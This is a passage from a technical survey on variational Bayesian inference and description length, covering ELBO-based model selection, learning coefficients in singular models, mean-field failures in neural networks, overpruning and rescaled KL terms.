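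Wang and Blei measure convergence in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Two distributions can be close in this sense and still have very different KL divergences from the prior, because a tiny probability far out in the tail can contribute a lot to a divergence. Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation*, close this hole. They prove that, with high probability,

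$$\text{ELBO} = \log p(D) - \frac12\log\frac{\prod_i V_{ii}}{\det V} + \text{error},$$

where the error shrinks roughly like $(\log n)^3/\sqrt n$. The matrix $V$ is the average curvature of the misfit under the distribution that really produced the data. This is the gap derived above, now with a rate. If the model also has a latent variable for every observation, the constant is larger, because $q$ ignores the dependence between the latent variables and the parameters too. Keeping correlations within blocks of parameters never makes the constant larger.

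### Choosing a model by ELBO, BIC or AIC

A constant error may still be harmless if the ELBO is used only to rank models. Zhang and Yang find that, for each model, the ELBO differs from minus half the BIC by a bounded amount, while the differences between models grow with $n$. Compared with the smallest model that contains the true distribution, a model too simple to contain it scores lower by an amount proportional to $n$, and a model with superfluous parameters scores lower by about $\tfrac12\log n$ for each of them. With enough data, both criteria therefore rank that smallest model first.

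Zhang and Yang argue that the ELBO usually approximates the log evidence better than BIC does. BIC drops the prior and a term of $\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$, while the ELBO includes both and misses only the correlations. The advantage depends on those correlations being moderate, because strong ones can make the mean-field gap larger than BIC's error. In their experiments, selection by the ELBO was less likely than selection by BIC to discard weak effects. Models chosen by the ELBO could also match the predictions of models chosen by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which penalizes each parameter by one nat, with far fewer parameters.

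If the aim is to estimate the distribution of the data and not to identify the true model, weaker conditions suffice. Chérief-Abdellatif (2018), in *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection*, requires only that the family of $q$ contains one good candidate for the true model. For some rate $r_n$, this candidate must have a KL divergence from the prior of at most $n r_n$ nats, and its predictions must diverge from the truth by at most $r_n$ nats per observation on average. In a regular model, a normal distribution of width about $1/\sqrt n$ around the true weights meets both requirements with $r_n$ of order $(d\log n)/n$. The theorem then bounds the expected error of the selected model by

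$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,r_n + \frac{\log(1/\pi_0)}{n(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the prior probability of the true model. The selected model may have the wrong number of parameters and still estimate the distribution at this rate. A second theorem covers the case where none of the candidates is true. The bound then also includes the divergence between the truth and the best available approximation.

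The requirement that $\alpha$ be less than 1 limits what the theorem implies for MDL. Chérief-Abdellatif multiplies the log-likelihood by $\alpha$, which gives the KL term a relative weight of $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the KL term counts double and the first factor in the bound is 3. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the objective approaches the variational code length, but the bound goes to infinity.

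These results leave open which criterion works best on a realistic amount of data. Penny tested this by simulation in *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (2012), where "free energy" is the neuroscience term for the ELBO. The first test used linear models of brain activity in people looking at faces. The full model had 12 coefficients and a nested one had 9, and the original recording had 351 measurements. Penny simulated data from each model at various noise levels and checked which criterion recovered the model that generated the data. The second test did the same with dynamic causal models, which use differential equations to describe how activity in one brain region influences another.

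The free energy selected models better than AIC or BIC, and Penny recommends it for comparing dynamic causal models. AIC and BIC penalize every parameter equally. At 351 measurements, three extra coefficients add 3 nats to the penalty under AIC and 8.8 under BIC, however well the data determine them. The free energy's penalty depends on how far each coefficient has moved from its prior and how much its uncertainty has narrowed, so a coefficient that the data barely affect adds almost nothing. Penny notes that BIC equals the free energy only with infinite data, flat priors and an exact variational posterior, and that these conditions are almost never met in practice.

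The simulations do not test the mean-field ELBO of a neural network, though. In the linear models, Penny treated the noise level as known, so the free energy was exactly the log evidence. In the dynamic causal models, $q$ allowed correlations between the parameters. Penny also set the prior's width in the linear test to the spread of the coefficients estimated from the original recording, which favours the free energy, the only one of the three criteria that uses a prior. Penny's complexity term also differs from the KL term, because Penny measures accuracy at the posterior mean. This moves the extra misfit of about $d/2$ nats into the complexity, as in MDL.

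### Conditions that a neural network would have to meet

Lanterman warns that users of such criteria often apply the final formula without checking the steps that lead to it. Full agreement between the total code length and the NML code length depends on the following conditions.

- **A fixed number of parameters, much smaller than $n$.** The errors in the quadratic approximation add up over the parameters. Grünwald cites work by Foster and Stine showing that the expansion of parametric complexity generally fails otherwise.
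- **Identifiable parameters and an invertible information matrix.** If $\det I$ is zero, $\tfrac12\log\det I$ is minus infinity and the formula has no meaning. Networks contain redundant weights, which violate this condition and change the coefficient of $\log n$ itself.
- **Data from a distribution in the class.** Otherwise the posterior's precision depends on the curvature $V$ under the real distribution, while Jeffreys' prior uses the curvature $I$ under the model. A difference of $\tfrac12\log(\det V/\det I)$ then remains, however much data there is.
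- **A smooth prior that is positive at the best weights.** As in bits-back coding, both sides must also fix it in advance.
- **Training that finds the best $q$.** The theorems describe the optimum of the objective, not the place where an optimiser happens to stop.

The first condition alone rules out many networks. Blier and Ollivier give the example of a network with a million weights for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training labels. The term $\tfrac d2\log_2 n$ is then about 7.8 million bits. But the parametric complexity cannot exceed the 166,000 bits needed to encode the labels without any model, so the large-sample formula overestimates the complexity by a factor of at least 47.

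Training can also fail to reach the optimum in much simpler models. Zhang and Yang study an algorithm that updates the distribution of one parameter at a time with the others fixed. It converges quickly when it starts near the solution, but it can diverge if it updates all the parameters simultaneously. In an example with three parameters, each round of simultaneous updates multiplies the error by $-4/3$. Networks use gradient methods instead, and these can leave the widths of $q$ far from their best values. When Olmo 3 was fine-tuned with IVON, most widths hardly moved from their initial values. A KL term computed from such widths mainly reflects those initial values, and no theorem about the optimum applies to it.

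Some theorems do not require the number of parameters to be fixed. Yan, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension*, prove a finite-sample version for a broad class of latent-variable models and apply it to mixtures of normal distributions.

Chérief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, studies regression with deep networks in which only a limited number of weights are non-zero. The prior is a distribution over which weights are non-zero and, given that choice, over their values. Variational inference learns smooth functions at nearly the best rate any method can achieve, and choosing the depth, width and number of non-zero weights by the ELBO keeps that rate even when the function's smoothness is unknown. The analysis allows for imperfect training by adding an optimisation error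 to the bound. Like the earlier theorem on model selection, it gives the log-likelihood a weight below 1. The result concerns prediction error, so it does not give the KL term a coefficient of $\log n$.

*Statistical Foundation of Variational Bayes Neural Networks* (Bhattacharya and Maiti, 2020) comes closer to the variational code length, since it gives the likelihood its full weight and uses a mean-field normal $q$. The networks have one hidden layer, whose width grows like $n^a$. Bhattacharya and Maiti assume that a network of this size approximates the true function well enough and that its weights do not grow too fast. The variational posterior then concentrates on networks whose predictions are close to the truth. Their bound on the remaining probability falls only like a power of $n$, whereas the bound for the exact posterior falls exponentially in a power of $n$.

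The proof bounds the posterior gap by a quantity that grows more slowly than $n^{1-\delta}$, for some $\delta$ below $1-a$. For example, if the width grows like $\sqrt n$ and $\delta = 0.4$, the gap may grow almost as fast as $n^{0.6}$. The gap divided by $n$ still vanishes, so the variational and Bayesian code lengths agree per observation. But $\tfrac d2\log n$ grows like $\sqrt n\log n$ in these networks, and $n^{0.6}$ eventually exceeds any multiple of that. The bound therefore allows a posterior gap larger than the entire complexity term predicted by the regular-model formula.

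## Why redundant weights break the large-sample argument

The large-sample argument assumes that every weight has its own effect on the predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption in many ways. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. Statisticians call a model singular if it is not regular. For such models $\tfrac d2\log n$ is generally the wrong penalty, and the KL term of a mean-field $q$ does not always match the right one.

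### The learning coefficient

The Bayesian code length depends on how much prior probability falls on weights that fit the data well. Let $\Delta(w)$ be the expected misfit per observation at weights $w$, minus its lowest possible value. After $n$ observations, weights with $\Delta(w)$ below about $1/n$ are barely distinguishable from the best ones. The complexity penalty is therefore roughly $-\log V(1/n)$, where $V(\varepsilon)$ is the prior probability that $\Delta(w)\le\varepsilon$.

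In a regular model this region is an ellipsoid. Each of its $d$ axes has a length proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ and the penalty is $\tfrac d2\log n$ plus a constant. Redundant weights stretch the region into valleys, which hold more of the prior. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews two decades of work on how the volume then shrinks. It is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ for small $\varepsilon$, which gives

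$$-\log p(D) = -\log p(D \mid w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term},$$

where $w^*$ are weights that generated the data. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. In a singular model with a smooth, positive prior, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$.

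Both $\lambda$ and $m$ are easy to find when $\Delta$ is a product of powers of the weights, $w_1^{2k_1}\cdots w_d^{2k_d}$, and the prior is positive at zero. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the $1/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of weights that attain this minimum. For $\Delta = a^2b^2$ this gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, and for $\Delta = a^2b^4$ it gives $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$. Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that changes of coordinates can bring any analytic $\Delta$ into this form, piece by piece. These changes also stretch the prior, so $1/(2k_j)$ is replaced by $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, where $h_j$ is the power of the $j$-th coordinate in the transformed prior.

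The learning coefficient, unlike a parameter count, depends on the distribution that produced the data. *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) illustrates this with a mixture of two normal distributions whose three free parameters are the two means and the mixing weight. If the data come from a genuine mixture, $\lambda = 3/2$, as BIC assumes. If they come from a single normal distribution, many settings of the three parameters describe it equally well, and $\lambda = 3/4$. Drton and Plummer simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100 and computed the evidence for each data set. The fitted penalties were $1.49\log n$ for the genuine mixture and $0.81\log n$ for the single normal distribution. Estimating the true distribution and looking up its $\lambda$ does not work, because $\lambda$ jumps from $3/2$ to $3/4$ when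 the two means merge.

### Two weights that act only through their product

The smallest network with a redundant weight has one input, one linear hidden unit and one output:

$$y = abx + \text{noise}.$$

Let the noise have standard deviation 1, the inputs have mean square 1, and both weights have the prior $N(0,1)$. If the true product is $c$, then $\Delta = (ab-c)^2/2$. Replacing the noisy excess misfit on a particular data set with $n\Delta$ keeps the calculations exact and does not affect how the code lengths grow.

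Suppose first that $c = 0$. The weights that fit perfectly form a cross, made up of the line $a = 0$ and the line $b = 0$. A factorised $q$ can follow one arm of the cross by holding $a$ near zero and leaving $b$ at its prior. If $a$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess misfit plus the KL term is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{2} + \frac12\big(\sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\big),$$

which is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/(n+1)$, where it equals $\tfrac12\log(n+1)$. This is the correct leading term, since $\lambda = 1/2$. The best factorised normal $q$ actually narrows both weights, each to a standard deviation of about $n^{-1/4}$, but this saves only about 0.7 bits at $n = 1{,}000$.

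If $c$ is not zero, the weights that fit perfectly form a curve, $b = c/a$, and a factorised $q$ cannot follow it. When $ab$ is nearly constant, so is $\log|a| + \log|b|$. Since $a$ and $b$ are independent under $q$, the variance of this sum is the sum of the two variances, so both $a$ and $b$ must be nearly constant. The expected misfit stays bounded only if both have a width of about $1/\sqrt n$, and each then adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the KL term. For $c = 1$, the best factorised normal $q$ centres both weights close to 1 with variance $1/n$, for a total of almost exactly $\log n + 1$ nats. The exact posterior spreads along the curve, and its total is only $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant.

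The table gives code lengths in bits, after subtracting the misfit at the true product.

| True product | Observations | Bayesian code | Best factorised normal $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 21.4 |

When the true product is 0, the posterior gap grows only like $\log\log n$, from about 1 bit to about 2 with a thousand times more data. When the true product is 1, the gap grows like $\tfrac12\log n$, from about 5 bits to about 10 over the same increase. The correlation gap of a regular model does not grow with $n$. Here the posterior keeps its length along the curve but gets narrower as $n$ grows, so the weights become more tightly dependent on each other.

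When the true product $ab$ is 1, the variational code length has a leading penalty of $\log n$, the same as BIC with two parameters. Parametric complexity depends only on the set of distributions in the model class. Since $y = abx$ describes the same set as $y = \beta x$, the redundant weight does not add to it. If the product must lie in a bounded range, the parametric complexity is therefore $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant. The KL term grows twice as fast, so the equivalence with MDL fails because the two penalties have different coefficients of $\log n$.

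Jeffreys' prior cannot restore the large-sample argument for this model. The information matrix has determinant zero at every pair $(a,b)$, so Jeffreys' prior density is zero everywhere. Watanabe notes that in singular models more generally, Jeffreys' prior is zero at the singularities, and using it makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$.

The excess adds up over a large model. Suppose a model has a million weights forming 500,000 separate products, each with a true value of 1 and independent inputs. Learning coefficients of independent parts add, so $\lambda = 250{,}000$ for the whole model, but the code length under a factorised $q$ grows as if $\lambda$ were 500,000. At ten million observations the excess is about 5.7 million bits, and every tenfold increase in the data adds another 830,000.

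### Coordinates in which the weights separate

Changing coordinates fixes the example. We can describe the two weights by their product $u = ab$ and by $b$, and carry the prior over to these coordinates. This leaves the KL divergence between any two distributions unchanged, but it changes which distributions count as factorised. For $c = 1$, suppose $q$ concentrates $u$ within about $1/\sqrt n$ of 1 and gives $b$ its prior distribution conditional on $u = 1$. The penalty is then $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant, and the posterior gap shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

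In these coordinates $\Delta = (u-1)^2/2$, which is the normal form once $u$ is measured from 1. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, prove that changing to normal-form coordinates works in general. The best mean-field ELBO then contains the correct $\lambda\log n$, with an error of order $\log\log n$ at most, even though the exact posterior can be far from factorised, as it is on the cross $ab = 0$. For two weights, they also analyse the steps of an algorithm that updates one factor of $q$ at a time, and show that no factorised $q$ improves on the order of their bound.

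Their neural network example is a single hidden unit, $y = \theta_1\tanh(\theta_2x) + \text{noise}$, whose true weights are both zero. Its normal form is $\xi_1^2\xi_2^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The change of coordinates leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged and rescales $\theta_2$ by a function of $\theta_2$ only, so independent weights stay independent. An ordinary mean-field $q$ over the original weights therefore also has the correct leading term. This result depends on the true function being zero. If it is nonzero, several inputs are enough to determine both weights, and the model is regular near them.

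Applying the theorem requires coordinates that depend on the unknown truth. In the product model, the original weights are already in normal form if $c = 0$, but if $c = 1$ the product is needed as a coordinate. The algebra is hard even when the truth is known. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give what they believe is the first algorithm that computes $\lambda$ exactly for any polynomial $\Delta$ in two variables. For larger models, researchers have exact values only in special cases, such as deep linear networks, and otherwise estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Surprisingly, the two-variable results show that $\lambda$ falls as the number of layers increases in some networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer.

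For mixture models in ordinary coordinates, Wang and Yang (2024), in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*, prove upper and lower bounds on the mean-field ELBO that match in their leading terms. When the model has more components than the data need, the ELBO does not recover the $\lambda\log n$ term of the evidence. Watanabe and Watanabe had bounded the ELBO of normal mixtures in 2006, but Wang and Yang explain that those bounds were too far apart to guarantee choosing the right model.

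The ELBO can still select the right number of components as $n$ grows, despite the wrong coefficient, because this only requires a penalty on superfluous components that grows with $n$. Wang and Yang prove that the ELBO has such a penalty. The variational posterior also tends to empty the superfluous components, as the exact posterior does. A ranking of models by ELBO can therefore be correct even when the KL term is a poor estimate of the Bayesian penalty. The proof covers mixtures built from exponential families, with a $q$ that keeps the dependence within blocks of parameters, and does not extend to neural networks.

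### What symmetries cost

A network with 100 interchangeable hidden units can have them ordered in $100!$ ways without changing the function it computes. The exact posterior gives every ordering equal weight, while a typical $q$ concentrates on one. In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) compare such a $q$ with a mixture that spreads it over all the equivalent settings. Both have the same expected misfit, so their code lengths differ only in the KL term. For permutations, this difference is between zero and the logarithm of the number of orderings.

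The KL penalty includes the most extra bits when the copies of $q$ made by reordering the units do not overlap. For 100 units, this maximum is $\log_2(100!)$, or about 525 bits. There are no extra bits if $q$ equals the prior, since reordering the units then leaves $q$ unchanged. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the network's output unchanged, which adds up to one bit per unit.

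These amounts are small for most networks. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, so 525 bits is less than 0.01 bits per parameter. The amounts also stop growing once the copies have separated, however much data arrives, so permutations alone leave the coefficient of $\log n$ unchanged.

Continuous symmetries add more to the code length. Rescaling a ReLU unit moves the weights along a curve without changing the output, as in the product model. If a network has 100 active ReLU units and no other redundancy, a factorised $q$ adds an extra $\tfrac12\log n$ for each unit. The total is about 790 bits with 60,000 labels, and it grows with $n$.

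Kurle and colleagues solve a linear model with many more redundant directions. The prediction is the average of $k$ weights, so changes that leave the average alone have no effect, and the other $k-1$ directions are free. They scale the prior variance of each weight with $k$ so that the prior over predictions stays the same. If the average has prior variance 1 and the noise has variance 1, the gap formula for normal posteriors gives

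$$\frac12\Big[k\log\Big(1+\frac nk\Big) - \log(1+n)\Big].$$

For ten weights this is 28 bits at $n = 1{,}000$ and 73 bits at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The leading term of the Bayesian penalty is $\tfrac12\log n$, about 5 and 10 bits at these two sample sizes, because the data determine only one number. With the factorised $q$, the corresponding term for the same number is $\tfrac{10}{2}\log n$.

In a regular model, the gap stays constant because the data narrow the posterior in every direction. Here the data narrow it in only one direction, and the prior alone determines it in the others. The mean-field $q$ cannot narrow along one diagonal direction without narrowing its distribution over every weight.

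Bits-back coding can recover the bits spent on a symmetry if the receiver can tell which of the equivalent versions the sender chose. For permutations, the sender could put the hidden units in a standard order, say by the size of their biases, and then use spare bits to choose how to shuffle them. The receiver sorts the units again to recover those bits. The method Flamich describes for storing language models does this with rotations, and *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) gives the details.

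Standard transformers, the architecture of most language models, do not have this rotational freedom. Their skip connections carry each block's input past the block unchanged, so a rotation inside the block would leave its output mismatched with that input. Experiments by He and colleagues used models already shrunk by the pruning method SliceGPT, which inserts a matrix into every skip connection. That matrix can absorb a rotation.

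A rotation in $D$ dimensions has $D(D-1)/2$ free parameters. For $D = 3{,}000$ at 16 bits each, one rotation can carry about 72 million bits, while reordering 3,000 units carries only about 30,000. With two rotations per block, He et al. calculated a saving of about 10% on the blocks. The saving on whole models was lower, at 3–5%, mainly because the large embedding and output matrices don't have this rotational freedom. Flamich's later figure was slightly higher than 3–5%.

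At SliceGPT's lowest setting, pruning made Llama-2-7B 9.4% smaller, and bits-back coding increased the reduction to 14.1%. The coding raised perplexity from 6.86 to 6.98. In exact arithmetic, perplexity would not have changed, but the receiver recovers each rotation from rounded weights and makes small errors. He et al. send corrections for the largest errors.

### A two-part code for singular models

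The failure of the mean-field KL term is a fault of the factorised $q$, and description length itself extends to singular models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a two-part code whose excess length over a code built on the true distribution is

$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

Instead of rounding each weight to a grid, Urdshals and colleagues choose a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a divergence $\varepsilon$ of one on the list. To each listed distribution they assign a codeword of length

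$$\log\frac{\text{volume of all allowed weights}}{\text{volume of the weights within }\varepsilon\text{ of this distribution}}.$$

A distribution that many weight settings can produce therefore has a short codeword. The sender picks the entry closest to the best fit and encodes the data with it. Making $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/n$ gives the best balance between fit and codeword length. By the volume law, the codeword length is then $\lambda\log n$. The proof assumes independent observations from a distribution inside the model, a finite set of possible outcomes, and a positive lower limit on every probability.

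The codeword length is also a KL term. If the prior $p$ is uniform and $q$ is $p$ restricted to the weights whose distributions lie within $\varepsilon$ of the chosen one, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ equals the logarithm above. This $q$ covers the whole valley of good weights, even if the valley curves, and the KL term grows with the correct coefficient. In the product model with $c = 1$, $q$ would cover a thin strip along the curve $b = 1/a$.

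Urdshals and colleagues then asked whether $\lambda$ predicts how coarsely one can round a trained network. A less formal version of the volume argument suggests that keeping the increase in loss below $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits per weight. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, using sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint they restricted the weights to evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

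Nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a transformer, so they estimated it near the trained weights $w^*$. The estimate uses random weights drawn from a posterior that a penalty confines to the neighbourhood of $w^*$ and whose likelihood has an adjustable strength $\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the random weights} - \text{loss at } w^*\big).$$

In a regular model with $\beta = 1$ and a weak penalty, the total training loss of posterior draws is on average $d/2$ nats above its minimum, where $d$ is the number of weights. With redundant weights, the average rise is smaller because the loss doesn't change along many directions in weight space.

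Checkpoints with a larger $\hat\lambda$ needed finer rounding. The relation was close to linear over much of training, with $R^2 = 0.98$ for the models in the main comparison, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues found related patterns for other forms of compression, such as replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

The experiment supports the theory less directly than the fit suggests. Both $\hat\lambda$ and the required precision rise during training, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints. The volume argument predicts a straight line for the number of bits, but the reported fit is for the number of allowed values, and the number of bits is the logarithm of that. The argument also applies only to small $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its leading term is at most half a bit per weight, because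 $\lambda$ cannot exceed $d/2$, so the terms it omits largely determine the actual precision. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that $\hat\lambda$ is sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differs from the true value.

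## Underfitting and rescaled KL terms

With a factorised $q$, redundant weights add heavily to the KL term, so training can reduce the term by using fewer of them. A network trained with the full KL term may have mostly inactive hidden units and fit even the training labels poorly. Practitioners often multiply the KL term by a factor below 1. This tends to improve predictions, but the objective is then no longer a code length.

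### How training switches off a hidden unit

In the two-weight network $y = abx$ with a true product of zero, a factorised $q$ could hold $a$ near zero and leave $b$ at its prior. Training can do the same to a hidden unit in a larger network. Once the unit's outgoing weight is close to zero, the unit hardly affects the output, so its incoming weights can return to the prior with little effect on the fit.

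Suppose a unit has 13 inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight, all with the prior $N(0,1)$. If each of the 15 weights has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 while the unit is in use, each takes 3.3 bits and the unit takes about 50. If the unit is switched off by moving the outgoing weight's mean to zero at the same standard deviation, the other 14 weights can return to the prior, and the whole unit takes 2.6 bits. Switching it off therefore shortens the description if the misfit rises by less than about 47 bits. The outgoing weight has to stay narrow, because at its prior width it would add random multiples of the unit's activation to the output.

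A unit may be inactive because using it would add more bits to the KL term than it would save in the misfit. The mean-field family may also overstate the bits required, if the exact posterior could use the unit with fewer bits by correlating its weights. Or the optimiser may be stuck. Early in training the unit has learned little, so the KL term can push its weights to zero mean before the misfit moves them anywhere useful. With an activation function such as tanh, the misfit then has no gradient with respect to the incoming or outgoing means, so the unit stays off.

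Comparing total code lengths helps distinguish these causes. If another $q$ from the same family gives a shorter total, the optimiser failed to find the best $q$. This does not explain Hinton and van Camp's trivial solution, which had the shortest total they found. If no factorised $q$ does better, a comparison with a less restricted posterior can show whether the restriction to factorised posteriors makes the code longer.

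### Overpruning in small networks

In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a network with 50 tanh units to predict Boston house prices. Training switched off 39 of the units. The variational objective fell throughout, but the misfit on the training data fell and then rose, a sign of underfitting.

To test whether the optimiser was responsible, they generated 5, 25 or 100 data points from a network with 50 hidden units and random weights, and started $q$ at those true weights with small widths. Training still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more data, so a bad starting point cannot explain the pruning. The pruning does not reflect the exact posterior either. After a few data points, the exact posterior should be uncertain about most outgoing weights, whereas $q$ was confident that they were zero.

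Fixing the widths of $q$ prevents this kind of pruning, because the incoming weights can no longer return to the prior. On six small regression data sets, Trippe and Turner found that fixed widths usually predicted slightly better than trained ones, though most of the differences were close to the standard errors. The clearest difference was on a yacht data set, where the average test log-likelihood was −0.70 with fixed widths and −1.00 with trained ones.

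They also suggest that overpruning, which they regard as a shortcoming, may explain why variational methods compress networks so well. Heavy pruning does little harm in some networks, though. They cite an experiment by Blundell and colleagues in which removing 98% of the weights of an MNIST network raised its error only from 1.24% to 1.39%. The pruning result alone does not show whether so few weights were enough for the task or the KL term had kept the others from learning anything.

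Slow optimisation can look much like underfitting. In *β-BNN* (2018), Hu, Moreno and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds and attributed its slow convergence to a KL term of about a million. Accuracy was 90.1% with the standard KL weight and 95.9% with less than 0.00001 times that weight. The smaller weight also changes the optimum, so the gain does not prove that the optimiser was trapped. Training with the small weight and then raising it to its full value would be a better test.

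### Wide networks that ignore the data

In a linear network the overcharge can be calculated. Let the network have one input and $M$ linear hidden units, with prior variance 1 for the incoming weights $a_m$ and $1/M$ for the outgoing weights $b_m$. The slope of the output is $\sum_m a_m b_m$, and its prior variance is 1 at every width. If $q$ treats all the weights as independent, an average slope of $s$ requires non-zero means, whose contribution to the KL term is at least

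$$\min_{\sum_m \mu_{a_m}\mu_{b_m} = s} \;\frac12\sum_m\big(\mu_{a_m}^2 + M\mu_{b_m}^2\big) = \sqrt M\,|s| .$$

Suppose there are $n$ observations with noise variance 1, inputs of mean square 1 and a least-squares slope of 1. Moving the average slope from zero to $s$ reduces the misfit by less than $n|s|$ nats. If the number of hidden units $M$ exceeds $n^2$, the KL term always rises by more than the misfit falls, so the best $q$ keeps an average slope of zero. With 100 observations, the average slope is therefore zero for networks with more than 10,000 hidden units, whereas the exact posterior for a wide network has an average slope of about 0.99.

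The factorised family causes the underfitting. In a network with a million units, a $q$ that could correlate each unit's incoming and outgoing weights would reach an average slope of 1 by giving every pair a correlation of 0.001. This would add half a nat to the KL term, whereas independent weights would add at least 1,000 nats. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, derive the width threshold for any number of inputs, after linearly transforming the inputs to make them uncorrelated. They also prove that at most one hidden unit has non-zero means at any global optimum, however wide the network.

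*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for nonlinear networks of any depth, under the following assumptions.

- The activation function is odd, so that $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and an extended version covers the sigmoid.
- The labels are real numbers with normal noise of fixed variance.
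- Every weight has the prior $N(0,1)$, and the inputs to each layer after the first are divided by $\sqrt M$.
- The data set stays fixed as the width $M$ grows, and $q$ is the best factorised normal distribution.

As $M$ goes to infinity, the predictions under $q$ then converge to those of the prior, except possibly for a constant shift from the output bias. The exact posterior's predictions converge to those of a Gaussian process fitted to the data.

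The proof starts from the fact that the best $q$ cannot have a worse objective than the prior, whose KL term is zero. The KL term of the best $q$ therefore cannot exceed the largest possible reduction in misfit, which has a limit that does not depend on the width. But a KL term of fixed size has less and less influence on a wider network. With one hidden layer, no output bias and $D$ inputs, it can move the average prediction at $x$ by at most

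$$\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

For inputs of mean square 1, a KL term of 100 nats can move the average prediction of a million-unit network by at most 0.094. A similar bound applies to the variance. The misfit therefore stays close to the prior's, which leaves too little improvement in fit to offset a positive KL term, so the KL term goes to zero. If the KL term were taken as a measure of complexity, the widest networks would count as the simplest.

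The theorem does not cover ReLU activations. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even when its incoming weights are at the prior, so shifting every outgoing mean by $1/\sqrt M$ changes the average prediction at any width and adds only half a nat to the KL term. Coker and colleagues use this to construct data for which a wide ReLU network's predictions do not converge to the prior's. In their experiments, however, wider networks fitted worse with both ReLU and tanh. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, they prove only that the mean and variance of the predictions converge to the prior's.

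Their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, the guarantee requires $M$ to be much larger than $n^2$, which is 3.6 billion for 60,000 labels. The effect can appear in much smaller networks. With two training points labelled −1 and 1, the average predictions of networks with more than 1,000 units were within about 0.01 of the prior's. But mean-field training does not always fail in large networks. Shen and colleagues successfully trained a ResNet-50 with the KL term at full weight.

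One remedy that Zhang and Randrianarisoa review replaces the divergence between distributions over weights with the divergence between the distributions over functions that those weights produce. The new divergence is never larger than the original, because different weights can give the same function. But it can be infinite if the prior is defined directly on functions.

### Multiplying the KL term by β

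The more common remedy keeps the distribution over weights and rescales its divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, list earlier work with $\beta$ from 1/2 down to 0.00001. When $\beta$ is below 1, the objective omits some of the bits needed to send the weights. In the earlier example of 99 measurements, $\beta = 0.1$ narrows $q$ from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.032. The weight then takes 4.44 bits instead of 2.79, but the objective counts only 0.44 bits. As $\beta$ approaches zero, a network that can fit every labelling gets a total near zero for all of them, and Kraft's inequality rules out a code with those lengths.

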